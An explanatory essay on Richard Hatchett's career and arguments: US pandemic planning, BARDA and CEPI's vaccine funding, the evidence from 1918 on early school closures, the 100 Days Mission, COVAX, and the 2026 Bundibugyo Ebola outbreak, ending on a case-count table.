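# Richard Hatchett, CEPI and the Case for Pandemic Preparedness

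## Hatchett's route from US pandemic planning to CEPI

Richard Hatchett is an American physician who since 2017 has led the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that pays for vaccines against epidemic threats. Before that, he spent about fifteen years working on emergency plans, drugs and vaccines for the US government.

Hatchett has publicly argued that communities should act early to slow a pandemic, with measures such as closing schools, instead of waiting until many people are ill. He has also argued that the world should be able to produce a safe and effective vaccine against an unknown virus within 100 days of recognising the threat, a goal that CEPI calls the 100 Days Mission. His third argument is that artificial intelligence makes biological threats easier to create but also helps the people who defend against them. The arguments for early action and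 faster vaccines draw on jobs he held before CEPI.

### From volunteer to official

On 11 September 2001 Hatchett was working in the urgent care centre of a New York cancer hospital, where staff spent the day preparing for a large number of patients who never came. The next morning he answered the city's call for medical volunteers. By his account in VUMC News' *Viruses, vaccines and VUSM influences*, he ended up in charge of the main triage facility for search-and-rescue workers at Ground Zero. Hundreds of volunteers had turned up and the city had no plan for using them, so they worked out credentials, security, supplies and staffing as they went. Afterwards Hatchett asked the people who had run parts of the operation how to do better next time. Their idea of a civilian medical reserve reached the Bush administration by the end of the year, and early in 2002 he went to Washington to help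 set up the Medical Reserve Corps, a national register of volunteers.

Hatchett's next posts overlapped, and biographies differ slightly about them. The fullest set of dates is in CEPI's (2017) announcement that its interim board had offered him the job. From 2005 to 2011 he was an associate director at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, responsible for radiation countermeasures research and emergency preparedness. While still listed there, he also held two White House posts. He was Director for Biodefense Policy on the Homeland Security Council in 2005 and 2006, and returned as Director for Medical Preparedness Policy in time for the 2009 influenza pandemic.

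In January 2011 Hatchett became deputy director and chief medical officer of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that pays for late-stage development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies. He was its acting director from March to November 2016. The World Bank's biography lists this as his most recent post before CEPI, but he was deputy director again by the time CEPI chose him in February 2017.

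### The 2006 pandemic plan

President George W. Bush announced the *National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza* on 1 November 2005, amid concern about H5N1 bird flu. Congress appropriated $3.8 billion the following month, according to Bush's letter introducing the strategy and its implementation plan. The strategy set out the approach, and the *Implementation Plan for the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza*, which the Homeland Security Council published in May 2006, assigned the tasks.

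If a new virus began to pass efficiently from person to person abroad, the plan called for the federal government to help other countries try to contain it and to try to delay its arrival in the United States. If that failed, every level of government and every part of society would have to take part in the response. The federal government also committed to giving the states clear criteria and tools for making decisions. According to California Healthline's *Federal Government Releases Pandemic Flu Plan*, the health department would run the medical response and the Department of Homeland Security would coordinate federal operations. The World Health Organization (WHO) would signal the start of the response once it had confirmed sustained human transmission. That arrangement looks weaker now that the United States has withdrawn from the WHO.

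CEPI's announcement calls Hatchett "a principal author" of the plan and credits him with helping to devise strategies to soften the consequences of a pandemic. It does not attribute particular chapters to him, so the plan may not reflect his views in every detail.

Before a vaccine exists, softening a pandemic's consequences depends largely on nonpharmaceutical interventions (NPIs). These measures slow an epidemic without drugs or vaccines, such as by closing schools or banning gatherings. Hatchett later looked for evidence about NPIs in the records of the 1918 influenza pandemic, and the argument over that evidence continues.

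### What happened in 2009

The first real test came from a different flu virus, H1N1, which appeared in the spring of 2009, a few months after Barack Obama took office. *Expertise Unheeded*, Inference's review of Michael Lewis's book *The Premonition*, reports that Carter Mecher, a physician who had worked on pandemic planning under Bush, advised closing schools, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised against it. Obama declined to close them.

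The virus infected 40 to 80 million Americans and killed about 12,500, by the review's figures, which is 1.6 to 3.1 deaths per 10,000 infections. The reviewer concludes that the decision was right but for the wrong reasons, because the numbers could easily have been much worse. That seems fair, since a mild outcome is weak evidence that waiting was a good bet when nobody yet knew how mild the virus would be.

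Mecher advised closing schools, but it is unclear whether Hatchett did too. Hatchett's recollections of 2009, in VUMC News, are mostly about how Obama took advice. Obama invited surviving members of the team behind the 1976 swine flu response to the White House and, Hatchett recalled, "listened intently" to them. According to Obama's account in The Week's *Obama describes how U.S. 'wasn't at all ready' for H1N1 pandemic*, they were worried because President Ford had rushed out a vaccine in 1976, and more Americans developed a neurological disorder connected to the vaccine than died of the flu. One of Ford's former staff told Obama to stay involved but let the experts run the process.

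Many schools closed anyway, by local decision. Klaiman, Kraemer and Stoto put the number at more than 700 in *Variability in school closure decisions in response to 2009 H1N1*. They found that the reasons for closing, the events that triggered a closure and who had the authority to order one all varied widely. The 2006 plan had promised clear criteria for this kind of decision, but in 2009 local officials were not using common criteria for school closures.

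The vaccine came too late to make up for any of this. In a 2017 Pharmafile interview, *Epidemic preparedness*, Hatchett said that it took about 26 weeks to get from identifying the virus to the first doses for the general public, and that the late autumn wave had passed before there was enough vaccine for everyone. Influenza should have been the easy case, since manufacturers make a new flu vaccine every year and regulators require only limited testing when the strain changes. A vaccine for an unfamiliar virus would take longer.

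### BARDA and the missing customer

BARDA pays for medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for health emergencies. It exists because companies have little reason to develop these products on their own. A company normally expects sales to cover the cost of trials and a factory, but a vaccine against Ebola or a biological attack may not sell for years, or ever.

Suppose, for illustration, that a vaccine would cost a company $500 million to develop, the chance of a large outbreak in the period the company cares about is one in ten, and an outbreak would bring in $1 billion. The expected revenue is $100 million, so the company should expect to lose $400 million. It can't easily fix this by raising the price. When CEPI launched, Bill Gates pointed out that epidemics are rare and that nobody will let a manufacturer charge a huge premium during one. A company that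 takes on an emergency vaccine may also have to interrupt production of something it sells every year.

BARDA's method is for the government to act as the missing customer. It works roughly like this:

1. Universities, companies and the National Institutes of Health do the early research that produces a candidate.
2. BARDA contracts with a company for the expensive later work, which includes larger trials, manufacturing at scale and preparing the case for approval.
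3. The agency typically pays in stages, and can take up or drop further stages as results come in.
4. For some threats the government then buys doses for a national stockpile, which gives the company a sale even if no outbreak comes.

Hatchett oversaw BARDA programmes on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, pandemic influenza, and emerging infections. He led or helped lead work on countermeasures for two new influenza viruses (H3N2v and H7N9), MERS, Ebola and Zika.

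The West African Ebola epidemic, which began in late 2013 and accelerated through the summer of 2014, showed the limits of the method. Researchers normally need an ongoing outbreak to find out whether a vaccine protects people, because they have to give it to people at risk of infection. Candidate Ebola vaccines already existed after most of a decade of work, funded mainly because of fears of bioterrorism. But Hatchett told Pharmafile that the first large trials began only in early 2015, when the epidemic was basically under control. Just one of them, in Guinea, produced definitive evidence that a vaccine worked. US regulators approved that vaccine in December 2019, more than three years after the epidemic ended.

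The outbreak ended before the trials of the other candidates could finish. In that situation, a funder must either keep paying for a product whose effect in people remains unproven or stop and face the same delay next time. Companies continued their work with public help. When CEPI launched in January 2017, Johnson & Johnson was still working to bring its Ebola vaccines to patients, and its chief scientist thanked BARDA and other public funders for their support.

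Hatchett has drawn two lessons from Ebola. He told VUMC News that the epidemic had proved it possible to run rigorous trials quickly in very poor conditions, and that this "changed the game forever", but he stressed to Pharmafile how late the trials had started. Together, these lessons suggest that most of the time that can be saved is in the years before an outbreak.

### How CEPI works

CEPI was meant to save that time. Four independent expert reports on the Ebola epidemic had called for a new way to stimulate vaccine development, according to Wellcome's *Global partnership launched to prevent epidemics with new vaccines*. The founders were the governments of India and Norway, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust (a British medical research charity) and the World Economic Forum. The first $460 million came from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome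 Trust. CEPI wanted $1 billion for its first five years and had $620 million by October 2017, six months after Hatchett arrived.

Expert teams had settled much of CEPI's design before Hatchett took over. In *Accelerating Vaccine Development for Epidemic Preparedness*, Hatchett (2017) told vaccine manufacturers that the teams had recommended funding development from late animal studies to phase 2 trials, which test a vaccine in people but do not usually need an outbreak. A vaccine that has come that far can be stockpiled, so doctors can begin the decisive trial within weeks of the disease appearing.

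Hatchett called this "just-in-case" investment. CEPI's first call for proposals covered MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah virus, with the aim of having two promising vaccine candidates for each. The other half of the portfolio, which he called "just-in-time", went into vaccine platforms. A platform is a reusable method for making vaccines. Developers insert the target of a new virus into it, much as flu manufacturers do each year.

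CEPI awards money to companies and research groups, usually after an open call, though an outbreak can also prompt awards. In August 2026 it promised up to $16.5 million to Minapharm, an Egyptian company, for a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a species of ebolavirus that was then causing a large outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The money covers the remaining laboratory and animal work and a first safety trial in people, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). The vaccine was the fifth candidate against the virus that CEPI had supported.

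The terms CEPI can demand in return for its funding have been contentious from early on. Its original policy required companies to share the data it had paid for and to sell vaccines at prices that people in need could afford. Companies would own any inventions, but CEPI kept "step-in" rights, which let it take a vaccine to another manufacturer if the first one withdrew. Large drug companies objected, and in December 2018 CEPI replaced the policy with a looser one. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, led the criticism of the change. CEPI answered that its commitment to access had not changed, that it had kept a form of the step-in rights, and that several manufacturers had refused to work under the old terms.

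CEPI's answer is believable, but it also exposes a weakness in the model. Companies don't expect to make much from epidemic vaccines, so CEPI has to pay them, and they lose little by refusing. A funder in that position will struggle to impose strict conditions unless it offers much more money.

CEPI's decisions are not Hatchett's alone. When CEPI set up its permanent board, it gave voting seats to investors and independent experts and made the chief executive a non-voting observer.

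Hatchett still holds the post in December 2026. CEPI (2026) announced in August that he would stay until April 2027, when Ibrahim Abubakar, an epidemiologist at University College London, would succeed him. Hatchett was one of five finalists to run the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (Sassmannshausen, 2026), but the fund gave the job to Mark Dybul on 28 October (Global Fund, 2026).

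Hatchett has spent much of his final year at CEPI raising money for a strategy that his successor will carry out. He told Reuters in February 2026 that epidemics were "a security problem, not just a global health problem", and said CEPI's work from 2027 to 2031 would cost $3.6 billion, of which it already had $1.1 billion. In September CEPI (2026) announced pledges totalling $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom, a little under a tenth of the remaining $2.5 billion.

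## The 1918 study and the case for closing early

Hatchett's case for acting early starts from how fast epidemics grow. While almost nobody is immune, cases double every few days, so a city that waits two weeks faces a far larger outbreak. He argues that a city should therefore introduce several NPIs together while few people have died, although that is also when the measures look least necessary.

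### The dispute inside government

When Hatchett and Carter Mecher put this plan to federal health officials in 2006, most specialists believed that such measures had failed when cities tried them in 1918. Hatchett called this "the conventional wisdom about 1918" when he spoke to Scientific American the following year. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures*, a 2006 review by a WHO writing group, gave the example of Edmonton in Canada. The city isolated the sick, closed schools, churches and theatres, and restricted business hours "without obvious impact on the epidemic". But the reviewers noted that there seemed to be no research that could detect a partial effect.

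Mecher was an intensive care physician from the Department of Veterans Affairs with almost no background in pandemic policy. According to The New York Times' *The Untold Story of the Birth of Social Distancing* (2020), he was impressed by a computer simulation of how much closing schools might reduce infections. Robert Glass, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, had developed the simulation from his 14-year-old daughter's class project. In a simulated town of 10,000 people, half caught the disease if the schools stayed open, but only 500 did if they closed. Hatchett, Mecher and their team were soon measuring school bus seats to work out how close together students sat.

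Officials met the plan with disbelief and some ridicule. D. A. Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, was one of its fiercest critics. He expected teenagers to leave home and meet at the mall, poor children to go without school meals, and hospital staff to miss work because their own children were at home. He preferred to let the pandemic spread, treat the sick and work quickly on a vaccine. His point about the mall was a good one, because closing schools can work as well as it did in Glass's simulation only if students stay apart.

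The Bush administration sided with Hatchett and Mecher, and the CDC made their approach official policy in February 2007. Their study of 1918 came out two months later. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had reviewed the evidence in December 2006 and concluded that the measures might help but that nobody should oversell them, according to CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007). So the government adopted the policy while the published evidence was still thin, which was a reasonable bet for a severe pandemic with no vaccine.

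### What the 2007 study found

In *Public Health Interventions and Epidemic Intensity during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (2007), Hatchett, Mecher and the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch used newspapers and other records to work out when each of 17 US cities had introduced any of 19 kinds of NPI. They then compared these dates with excess deaths from pneumonia and influenza (those above the number expected from earlier years) between 8 September and 28 December 1918.

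They counted a measure as early if the city introduced it before its cumulative excess deaths reached 20 per 100,000 people. A single calendar date would not have worked as the cutoff, because the virus reached Boston weeks before it reached the Midwest.

The paper's main example compares Philadelphia and St. Louis. Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September. It still held a war bond parade on 28 September, which hundreds of thousands of people attended. Closures began on 3 October. According to the Influenza Archive's history of the city's epidemic, the state health commissioner ordered places of amusement across Pennsylvania to shut that day. St. Louis reported its first civilian cases on 5 October and introduced broad closures on 7 October.

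Philadelphia took about 14 days longer than St. Louis to act, counting from each city's first reported cases. Hatchett and colleagues estimated that this delay equaled three to five doubling times, enough for an outbreak to grow to 8 to 32 times its size. Philadelphia's excess deaths peaked at 257 per 100,000 people in a single week, about eight times the peak of 31 in St. Louis while that city's measures were in force. Over the whole study period, Philadelphia's death rate was about twice as high, at 719 per 100,000 compared with 347 in St. Louis.

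The other cities showed the same pattern less dramatically. Those that introduced four or more measures early had a median peak of 65 weekly deaths per 100,000, compared with 146 in cities that introduced three or fewer. Early action was associated with peaks about 50% lower but total deaths only about 20% lower, and the statistical support for the difference in total deaths was weaker.

Cities that closed schools, churches and theatres early had lower peak death rates, but no single measure was associated with lower total deaths. This doesn't show that any particular measure was useless, because cities tended to introduce several measures at once, and 17 cities are too few to separate the effects of 19 measures.

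Few cities kept their measures for more than six weeks, and the virus tended to spread again after the measures ended. Cities with low first peaks were at greater risk of a large second wave, because more of their residents had never caught the virus.

### Why the peak falls more than the total

A simple calculation shows why temporary measures can lower the peak much more than the total. It uses round numbers for illustration and is not a result of the study.

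Let R0 be the number of people whom one case infects, on average, when nobody is immune. Estimates for 1918 are mostly between 2 and 3, according to the review *Modeling influenza epidemics and pandemics*, so take R0 = 2. Suppose that everyone mixes evenly and that a fraction z of the population eventually catches the virus. Each person then faces R0 × z infectious contacts on average, and the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−R0 z). Everyone who does not escape falls ill, which gives the final-size equation:

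z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

At R0 = 2 the solution is about 0.80, so an unchecked epidemic infects about 80% of people.

The epidemic starts to shrink well before that. Once half the population is immune, each case infects only one other person on average, and the number of cases stops growing. But many people are still infectious, and the epidemic infects another 30% of the population as it dies down. Ideal temporary measures would prevent this overshoot by slowing the virus so that the epidemic ends just as half the population becomes immune.

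Temporary measures cannot keep total infections below 50% of the population unless a vaccine arrives, because a population with less immunity than that can have a new epidemic as soon as the measures end. Stricter measures can even lead to more infections if a city lifts them too soon. Suppose a city holds infections to 20% and then reopens with a few cases left. Each case infects 1.6 others, and by the same reasoning the total reaches about 71%.

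The peak has no such lower limit. A city can in principle keep weekly cases as low as it likes while its measures remain in place.

This is why planners talk about buying time for a vaccine. Lipsitch told CIDRAP News that apart from this, "Anything else is just delay." That seems too strong, because in the illustration well-timed measures prevent more than a third of infections without a vaccine. A lower peak may also save lives by itself, since a hospital can treat more patients properly if they don't all arrive in the same fortnight.

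### Orders and behaviour

Michael Osterholm, who directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News, had a different objection. He pointed out that the records show what cities ordered but not what people did, and that "unfortunately we will never have the details". People in St. Louis may have ignored the orders, or they may have stayed at home out of fear. Hatchett replied that "what matters is the outcome". In his view, a city needs to know that its actions can reduce transmission, and it matters less whether they do so directly or by changing what people do in private.

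Hatchett's reply works if the orders caused the private behaviour, for example by alarming people, but not if fear caused both, because the orders might then have added very little. There is some evidence of such fear. Bootsma and Ferguson, in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007), concluded that people cut their contacts when many around them were dying. However, the cities that acted early did so before they had many deaths, so local fear is a poor explanation for their low peaks, although news from the East Coast could still have frightened people there.

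### Did early action save lives overall?

Other researchers have mostly agreed with Hatchett and colleagues about the peak. They disagree more about total deaths.

Bootsma and Ferguson fitted a mathematical model to 16 cities. They estimated that the best interventions cut transmission by up to 30–50%, but that total mortality fell by only 10–30% in the most successful cities. They accepted that "Causality will never be proven", because cities nearly always introduced measures as cases rose and removed them after the peak.

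*Nonpharmaceutical interventions implemented by US cities during the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 cities and followed deaths until 22 February 1919, eight weeks longer than Hatchett and colleagues had. The extra weeks included second peaks in some cities, such as San Francisco. Even with these later deaths counted, cities that acted earlier tended to have fewer deaths in total. The correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so most of the variation between cities had other causes. Cities that kept measures for longer also tended to have fewer deaths.

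The historian John Barry then attacked the data behind this result, though he criticised Markel's study, not Hatchett's. Markel and colleagues had recorded New York as the earliest city to act because its health commissioner had announced a quarantine to the press. Barry (2007), in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, argued that the quarantine never happened. The health department's reports did not mention it, though they were detailed enough to include the number of laboratory flasks washed. He also found that Chicago closed its theatres about three weeks after the date the study gave for the city's action. Markel's team defended the New York quarantine with newspaper reports, but Barry traced those back to the same commissioner. Barry's argument about New York seems stronger, but he stressed that the errors did not disprove the benefits of NPIs.

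The most sceptical analysis is the economist Robert Barro's *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic* (2020), which extended Markel's data to 45 cities. A city with many deaths has more reason to keep its schools closed, which can make closures look less useful than they are. To try to correct for this, Barro used each city's distance from Boston, where the autumn wave first took hold, to predict how long it would keep its measures, since distant cities had more warning and tended to do more.

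With this method, longer measures clearly flattened the peak relative to the average week, but their effect on total deaths was small and not statistically significant. Barro also reran the analysis assuming that New York had no quarantine, and the results hardly changed.

This is weaker evidence against Hatchett than it sounds. Barro's central estimate implies that about 47 extra days of measures, summed across school closures, gathering bans and quarantine, cut total deaths by about 8%. His standard error allows for anything from about 23% fewer deaths to about 6% more. That range includes a benefit of the size that Hatchett and colleagues reported, as well as no benefit at all. Barro also mainly measured how long cities kept their measures, while Hatchett's claim is about how soon they started. In one of Barro's simpler regressions, a week's delay was associated with roughly 8% more deaths,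 but this result was no longer statistically significant when he used distance from Boston.

Barro offered two explanations for the weak effect on total deaths: either cities stopped too soon, after closing schools for an average of 36 days, or the measures only postponed deaths. He thought Australia's experience favoured the first. A strict maritime quarantine kept the pandemic out of Australia throughout 1918. The virus arrived in 1919, but only about 0.3% of Australians died, compared with an average of 1.4% across 48 countries. Sealing off an island is a very different policy from closing schools in St. Louis, but the example shows that a long enough delay can save lives without an effective vaccine.

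*Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) reached a more favourable result. It found that cities which acted both quickly and aggressively had up to 34% fewer influenza and pneumonia deaths. It also found no sign that acting this way weakened their economies, which bears on Henderson's warning about economic damage. But these cities are a poor guide to the economic cost of a modern lockdown because, as Barro notes, American cities in 1918 staggered business hours and did not shut businesses on a broad scale.

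Most of this work is consistent with a modest reduction in total deaths, perhaps 10–30% in the cities that responded best. The evidence for a lower peak is much stronger.

### Early warnings about COVID-19

In January 2020 some of the people who had written the Bush-era plans began trading emails about a new virus in China. They called the chain "Red Dawn", after a 1984 film about an invasion of the United States. Mecher, one of the main contributors, wrote on 28 January, "Anyway you cut it, this is going to be bad." Hatchett was also a member, according to ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save America* (2020). The group wanted officials to shift their focus from keeping the virus out to preparing the public for measures that would slow its spread.

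Hatchett publicly warned about Covid-19 in an interview with Britain's Channel 4 News on 6 March 2020. He called it the most frightening disease he had encountered in his career, including Ebola, because it was both very infectious and many times more lethal than flu. Britain closed its schools two weeks later.

The group was right about the virus but was asking for drastic action on limited evidence. In mid-February the United States had 13 confirmed cases, and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, was still describing the risk to Americans as low. Matthew Hepburn, an Army doctor on the chain, argued for treating the outbreak as a pandemic at once, since officials could always scale back if it faded. This is probably the best answer to the worry that acting early will sometimes mean closing schools for a virus as mild as the one in 2009. But it depends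 on governments scaling back, which many found hard.

The 2020 closures went well beyond what Hatchett and Mecher had proposed. The New York Times reports that the American shutdown was much bigger than Mecher and others had thought necessary or practical. Some countries kept schools fully or partly closed for more than 70 weeks, compared with an average of about five weeks in American cities in 1918.

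In *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the epidemics of 74 countries from 2020 to 2022, then ran it again with schools open. Their central estimates had closures reducing peak pressure on hospitals in 72 countries and deaths in 65. But the uncertainty was very wide. The entire 95% range indicated a benefit in only 20 countries for deaths and 13 for hospital pressure.

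By the central estimates, Thailand gained the most from closures, with 73% fewer deaths, and Britain did worst, with 7% more. For the United States and most of the European countries, the estimate was a reduction of less than 10% or a small increase. In the model, closures in Britain protected children but shifted infections towards older people, who were more likely to die. In Indonesia, closures prevented a large wave in 2020, which left more people without immunity when the more dangerous Delta variant arrived. The final-size calculation leaves out both problems because it treats everyone as equally vulnerable and assumes that the virus does not change.

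Longer school closures did not reliably reduce deaths by more. The Philippines and Honduras each closed schools for more than 70 weeks and reduced deaths by an estimated 14% and 20%, while Japan's five weeks of closures reduced them by an estimated 26%. This is compatible with Hatchett's emphasis on timing but does not test it, because Ragonnet and colleagues studied only one of the several measures he recommends and did not compare countries that closed schools early with countries that waited.

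## Disease X and the goal of a vaccine in 100 days

Early closures can lower an epidemic's peak, but most people stay vulnerable until they catch the virus or get a vaccine. In 2020 the first COVID-19 vaccine took almost eleven months. Hatchett argues that a vaccine for the next pandemic should take 100 days, even if the virus is new to science.

### Preparing by virus family

In 2018 the WHO added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases as a placeholder for a future epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. COVID-19 fitted the description less than two years later.

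"Outbreaks and pandemics will occur," Hatchett wrote in an article about faster vaccines. In its strategy for 2027 to 2031, CEPI (2026) adds that nobody can predict exactly where the next outbreak will be or what will cause it. Hatchett's solution is to prepare for whole families of viruses, because a new virus will probably belong to a family scientists already know.

In *The 100-Day Imperative*, a speech at Imperial College London on 10 June, Hatchett (2026) used Bundibugyo virus as his example. "We are not prepared for this specific virus," he said, but it belongs to the filoviruses, which scientists know well. They knew which part of the virus to target and had vaccine designs they could adapt. In animal experiments, single doses had protected against closely related viruses. He wants CEPI to be as well prepared for other dangerous virus families as it was for this one.

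COVID-19 vaccines show how such a head start works. Researchers studying MERS, another coronavirus disease, had found that the spike protein changes shape as the virus enters a cell, and that two small alterations hold the spike in its original shape, which antibodies most need to recognise. When the new coronavirus's genetic sequence came out in January 2020, Moderna and its government partners could make the same alterations to the new virus's spike within days. CEPI's *Disease X* page describes a library of this kind of knowledge for each priority family, including sequences, the proteins that viruses use to attach to cells, and design software.

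The next virus could still come from a family that nobody prepared for, or from a well-studied family and resist vaccines anyway, as HIV has for more than forty years. A vaccine against one virus also doesn't necessarily protect against its relatives. Ervebo, which the Guinea trial proved effective against the Zaire species of Ebola, may or may not work against the Bundibugyo species. Knowing the family mainly saves time on design, and researchers must still test the vaccine in people.

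### What has to happen in 100 days

Britain launched the 100 Days Mission with CEPI during its 2021 presidency of the G7, and G20 leaders later endorsed it, according to Victor Dzau in *100 Days Mission*. The 100 days start "only once you have detected and characterized a threat," says Lucera (2026), CEPI's director of strategy, in *From pandemic to preparedness*. Any weeks in which a virus spreads unnoticed therefore don't count toward the total.

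The endpoint of the 100 days is less clear. A British minister, quoted in CEPI's September funding announcement, spoke of vaccines "ready for approval" by day 100. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* describes a plan to manufacture and deploy them within that time, which is much harder. The mission's best-known statistic comes from modelling, cited by CEPI, in which COVID-19 vaccines within 100 days would have saved more than 8 million lives. That estimate assumes people could get the vaccines, which readiness for approval alone would not ensure.

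In 2020 the process took 326 days, from the publication of the virus's sequence on 11 January to Britain's authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. Designing the vaccine took up little of that time. Moderna injected its first volunteer on day 65. Pfizer started its large trial on 27 July and announced the first efficacy result 105 days later, on 9 November, so that step alone took longer than the 100 days the mission allows for the whole process.

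A 100-day vaccine would therefore normally need emergency authorisation before a full efficacy trial finished. Regulators would rely on early safety data and on the immune response, which is much more informative if researchers already know what level protects people. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* asks for validated immune measurements, trial protocols that regulators approve in advance, factories that rehearse for emergencies, and funding that combines development grants with advance purchases.

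In the June speech, Hatchett listed three requirements. Vaccine technology must be ready across virus families, manufacturers and regulators must agree on their procedures beforehand, and people and institutions must have "operational readiness", meaning they can carry out the plans.

### How much safety can a quick trial establish?

Rogers reports in *CEPI-backed Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial launched by Oxford Vaccine Group* that the first trial of Oxford's Bundibugyo vaccine has 50 volunteers. If none of them had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. If a side effect affects each person with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n. A trial of 30,000 people with no serious reactions would lower the limit to one in 10,000.

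Even a trial of that size could miss the clotting disorder that Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine caused in about 15 of every million people given a first dose in Britain. A familiar platform reduces the uncertainty, because people have already received billions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines based on Oxford's and Moderna's technologies. But experience with a platform can't reveal every risk of a new vaccine, and the Bundibugyo candidate uses the same platform as the vaccine that caused the clots.

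Whether a vaccine developed in 100 days is safe enough to use depends on the disease. Someone exposed to a virus that kills half of those with confirmed infections has good reason to accept a vaccine with limited safety data. For the 2009 flu, which killed about two in every 10,000 people infected, the balance of risk and benefit would have been much worse for most healthy adults. Governments would need to know roughly how deadly a virus is before offering such a vaccine to everyone.

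### COVAX and the patent dispute

On 23 January 2020, when the world had only hundreds of confirmed COVID-19 cases, CEPI announced funding for vaccines from Moderna, Inovio and the University of Queensland. Only Moderna's came into wide use, and the US government paid for most of its development. Queensland dropped its candidate after it caused false positive HIV tests. CEPI later committed much larger sums to other vaccines, including up to $388 million for Novavax. The health policy group KFF reports in *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2026) that CEPI helped develop seven COVID-19 vaccines that regulators licensed.

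Hatchett also worried about who would get the doses. He and Seth Berkley, who then led Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, devised COVAX. Countries would buy vaccines from many manufacturers through one scheme and share the doses largely by population, with donors paying for the poorest countries. Buying from many manufacturers would also protect rich countries if the vaccines they had backed failed.

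COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It reached its first billion in mid-January 2022 and had delivered nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023. Rich countries had little reason to wait for a shared supply, so they also bought directly from manufacturers. COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India halted most vaccine exports in spring 2021 when its own epidemic surged.

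India and South Africa proposed in October 2020 that the World Trade Organization suspend intellectual property rules for COVID-19 products. Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for the waiver, arguing that companies should not control who could make vaccines in a pandemic. Hatchett did not think patents were the main cause of the shortages.

The evidence mostly supports him on patents themselves. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market in 2021. Manufacturers also needed ingredients, equipment and detailed instructions. But Moderna controlled many of those instructions, and the proposed waiver covered trade secrets as well as patents. The waiver's supporters were right that companies' control over knowledge limited supply, even if the waiver would not have forced any company to teach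 a rival.

The resentment has lasted. In International Health Policies' *IHP news 906* (2026), editor Kristof Decoster argues that European leaders should apologise for letting Pfizer and others earn billions from largely public research. He thinks the profits fed conspiracy theories and damaged trust in science, and says he has heard no apology from Berkley, among others. Decoster gives no evidence of the effect's size, but a vaccine made in 100 days would depend on public trust even more than the COVID-19 vaccines did.

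CEPI negotiated access to the Bundibugyo vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. If regulators license Moderna's vaccine, the company must offer poorer countries at least 500,000 doses at reduced prices, according to CEPI (2026). CEPI is in a better position than COVAX was in 2020, although no rich country is competing for these doses.

### The Bundibugyo test

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026. Scientists had identified Bundibugyo in 2007 and it had caused two earlier outbreaks, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026). It was therefore not a Disease X, and should have been an easier test for the mission. But researchers had concentrated on the more common Zaire species, and nobody had a Bundibugyo vaccine in clinical development when the outbreak began.

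Within two weeks CEPI had committed more than $60 million to three vaccine platforms. ASCP's *CEPI To Donate Around $60M To Moderna, Others* (2026) lists up to $50 million for Moderna, up to $8.6 million for Oxford and an initial $3.2 million for the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative. Hatchett said on 10 June that some candidates could enter clinical trials within two months, and Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 3 August.

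*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026), written for CEPI, reports that researchers took 80 days to get from the first reported case to the first vaccine dose in a person. The same step took more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic. Lurie and Kelland credit earlier investment for the speed, and the Serum Institute needed only 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for Oxford's first trials. However, Moderna took about two weeks less in 2020 to get from the publication of the coronavirus's sequence to a first dose.

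Efficacy testing was slower. The main trial, Tumaini, gave its first dose on 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). It uses ring vaccination, in which teams find the contacts of each confirmed patient and offer them a vaccine. The trial can test several candidates under one protocol, but it began with Ervebo. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that Oxford's vaccine joined on 30 November, day 199. Moderna's is due to follow. The WHO expects results in early 2027, according to its statement in allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026).

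Meanwhile the outbreak became the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. The table combines Hatchett's and Epicentre's figures with those in WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) and CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). The counts cover only the Congo.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Vaccines designed for Bundibugyo | Source for counts |
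|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 25 | 550 | 101 | None yet in human trials | Hatchett |
| 26 August | 103 | 5,794 | 2,786 | Two in first human trials | WHO |
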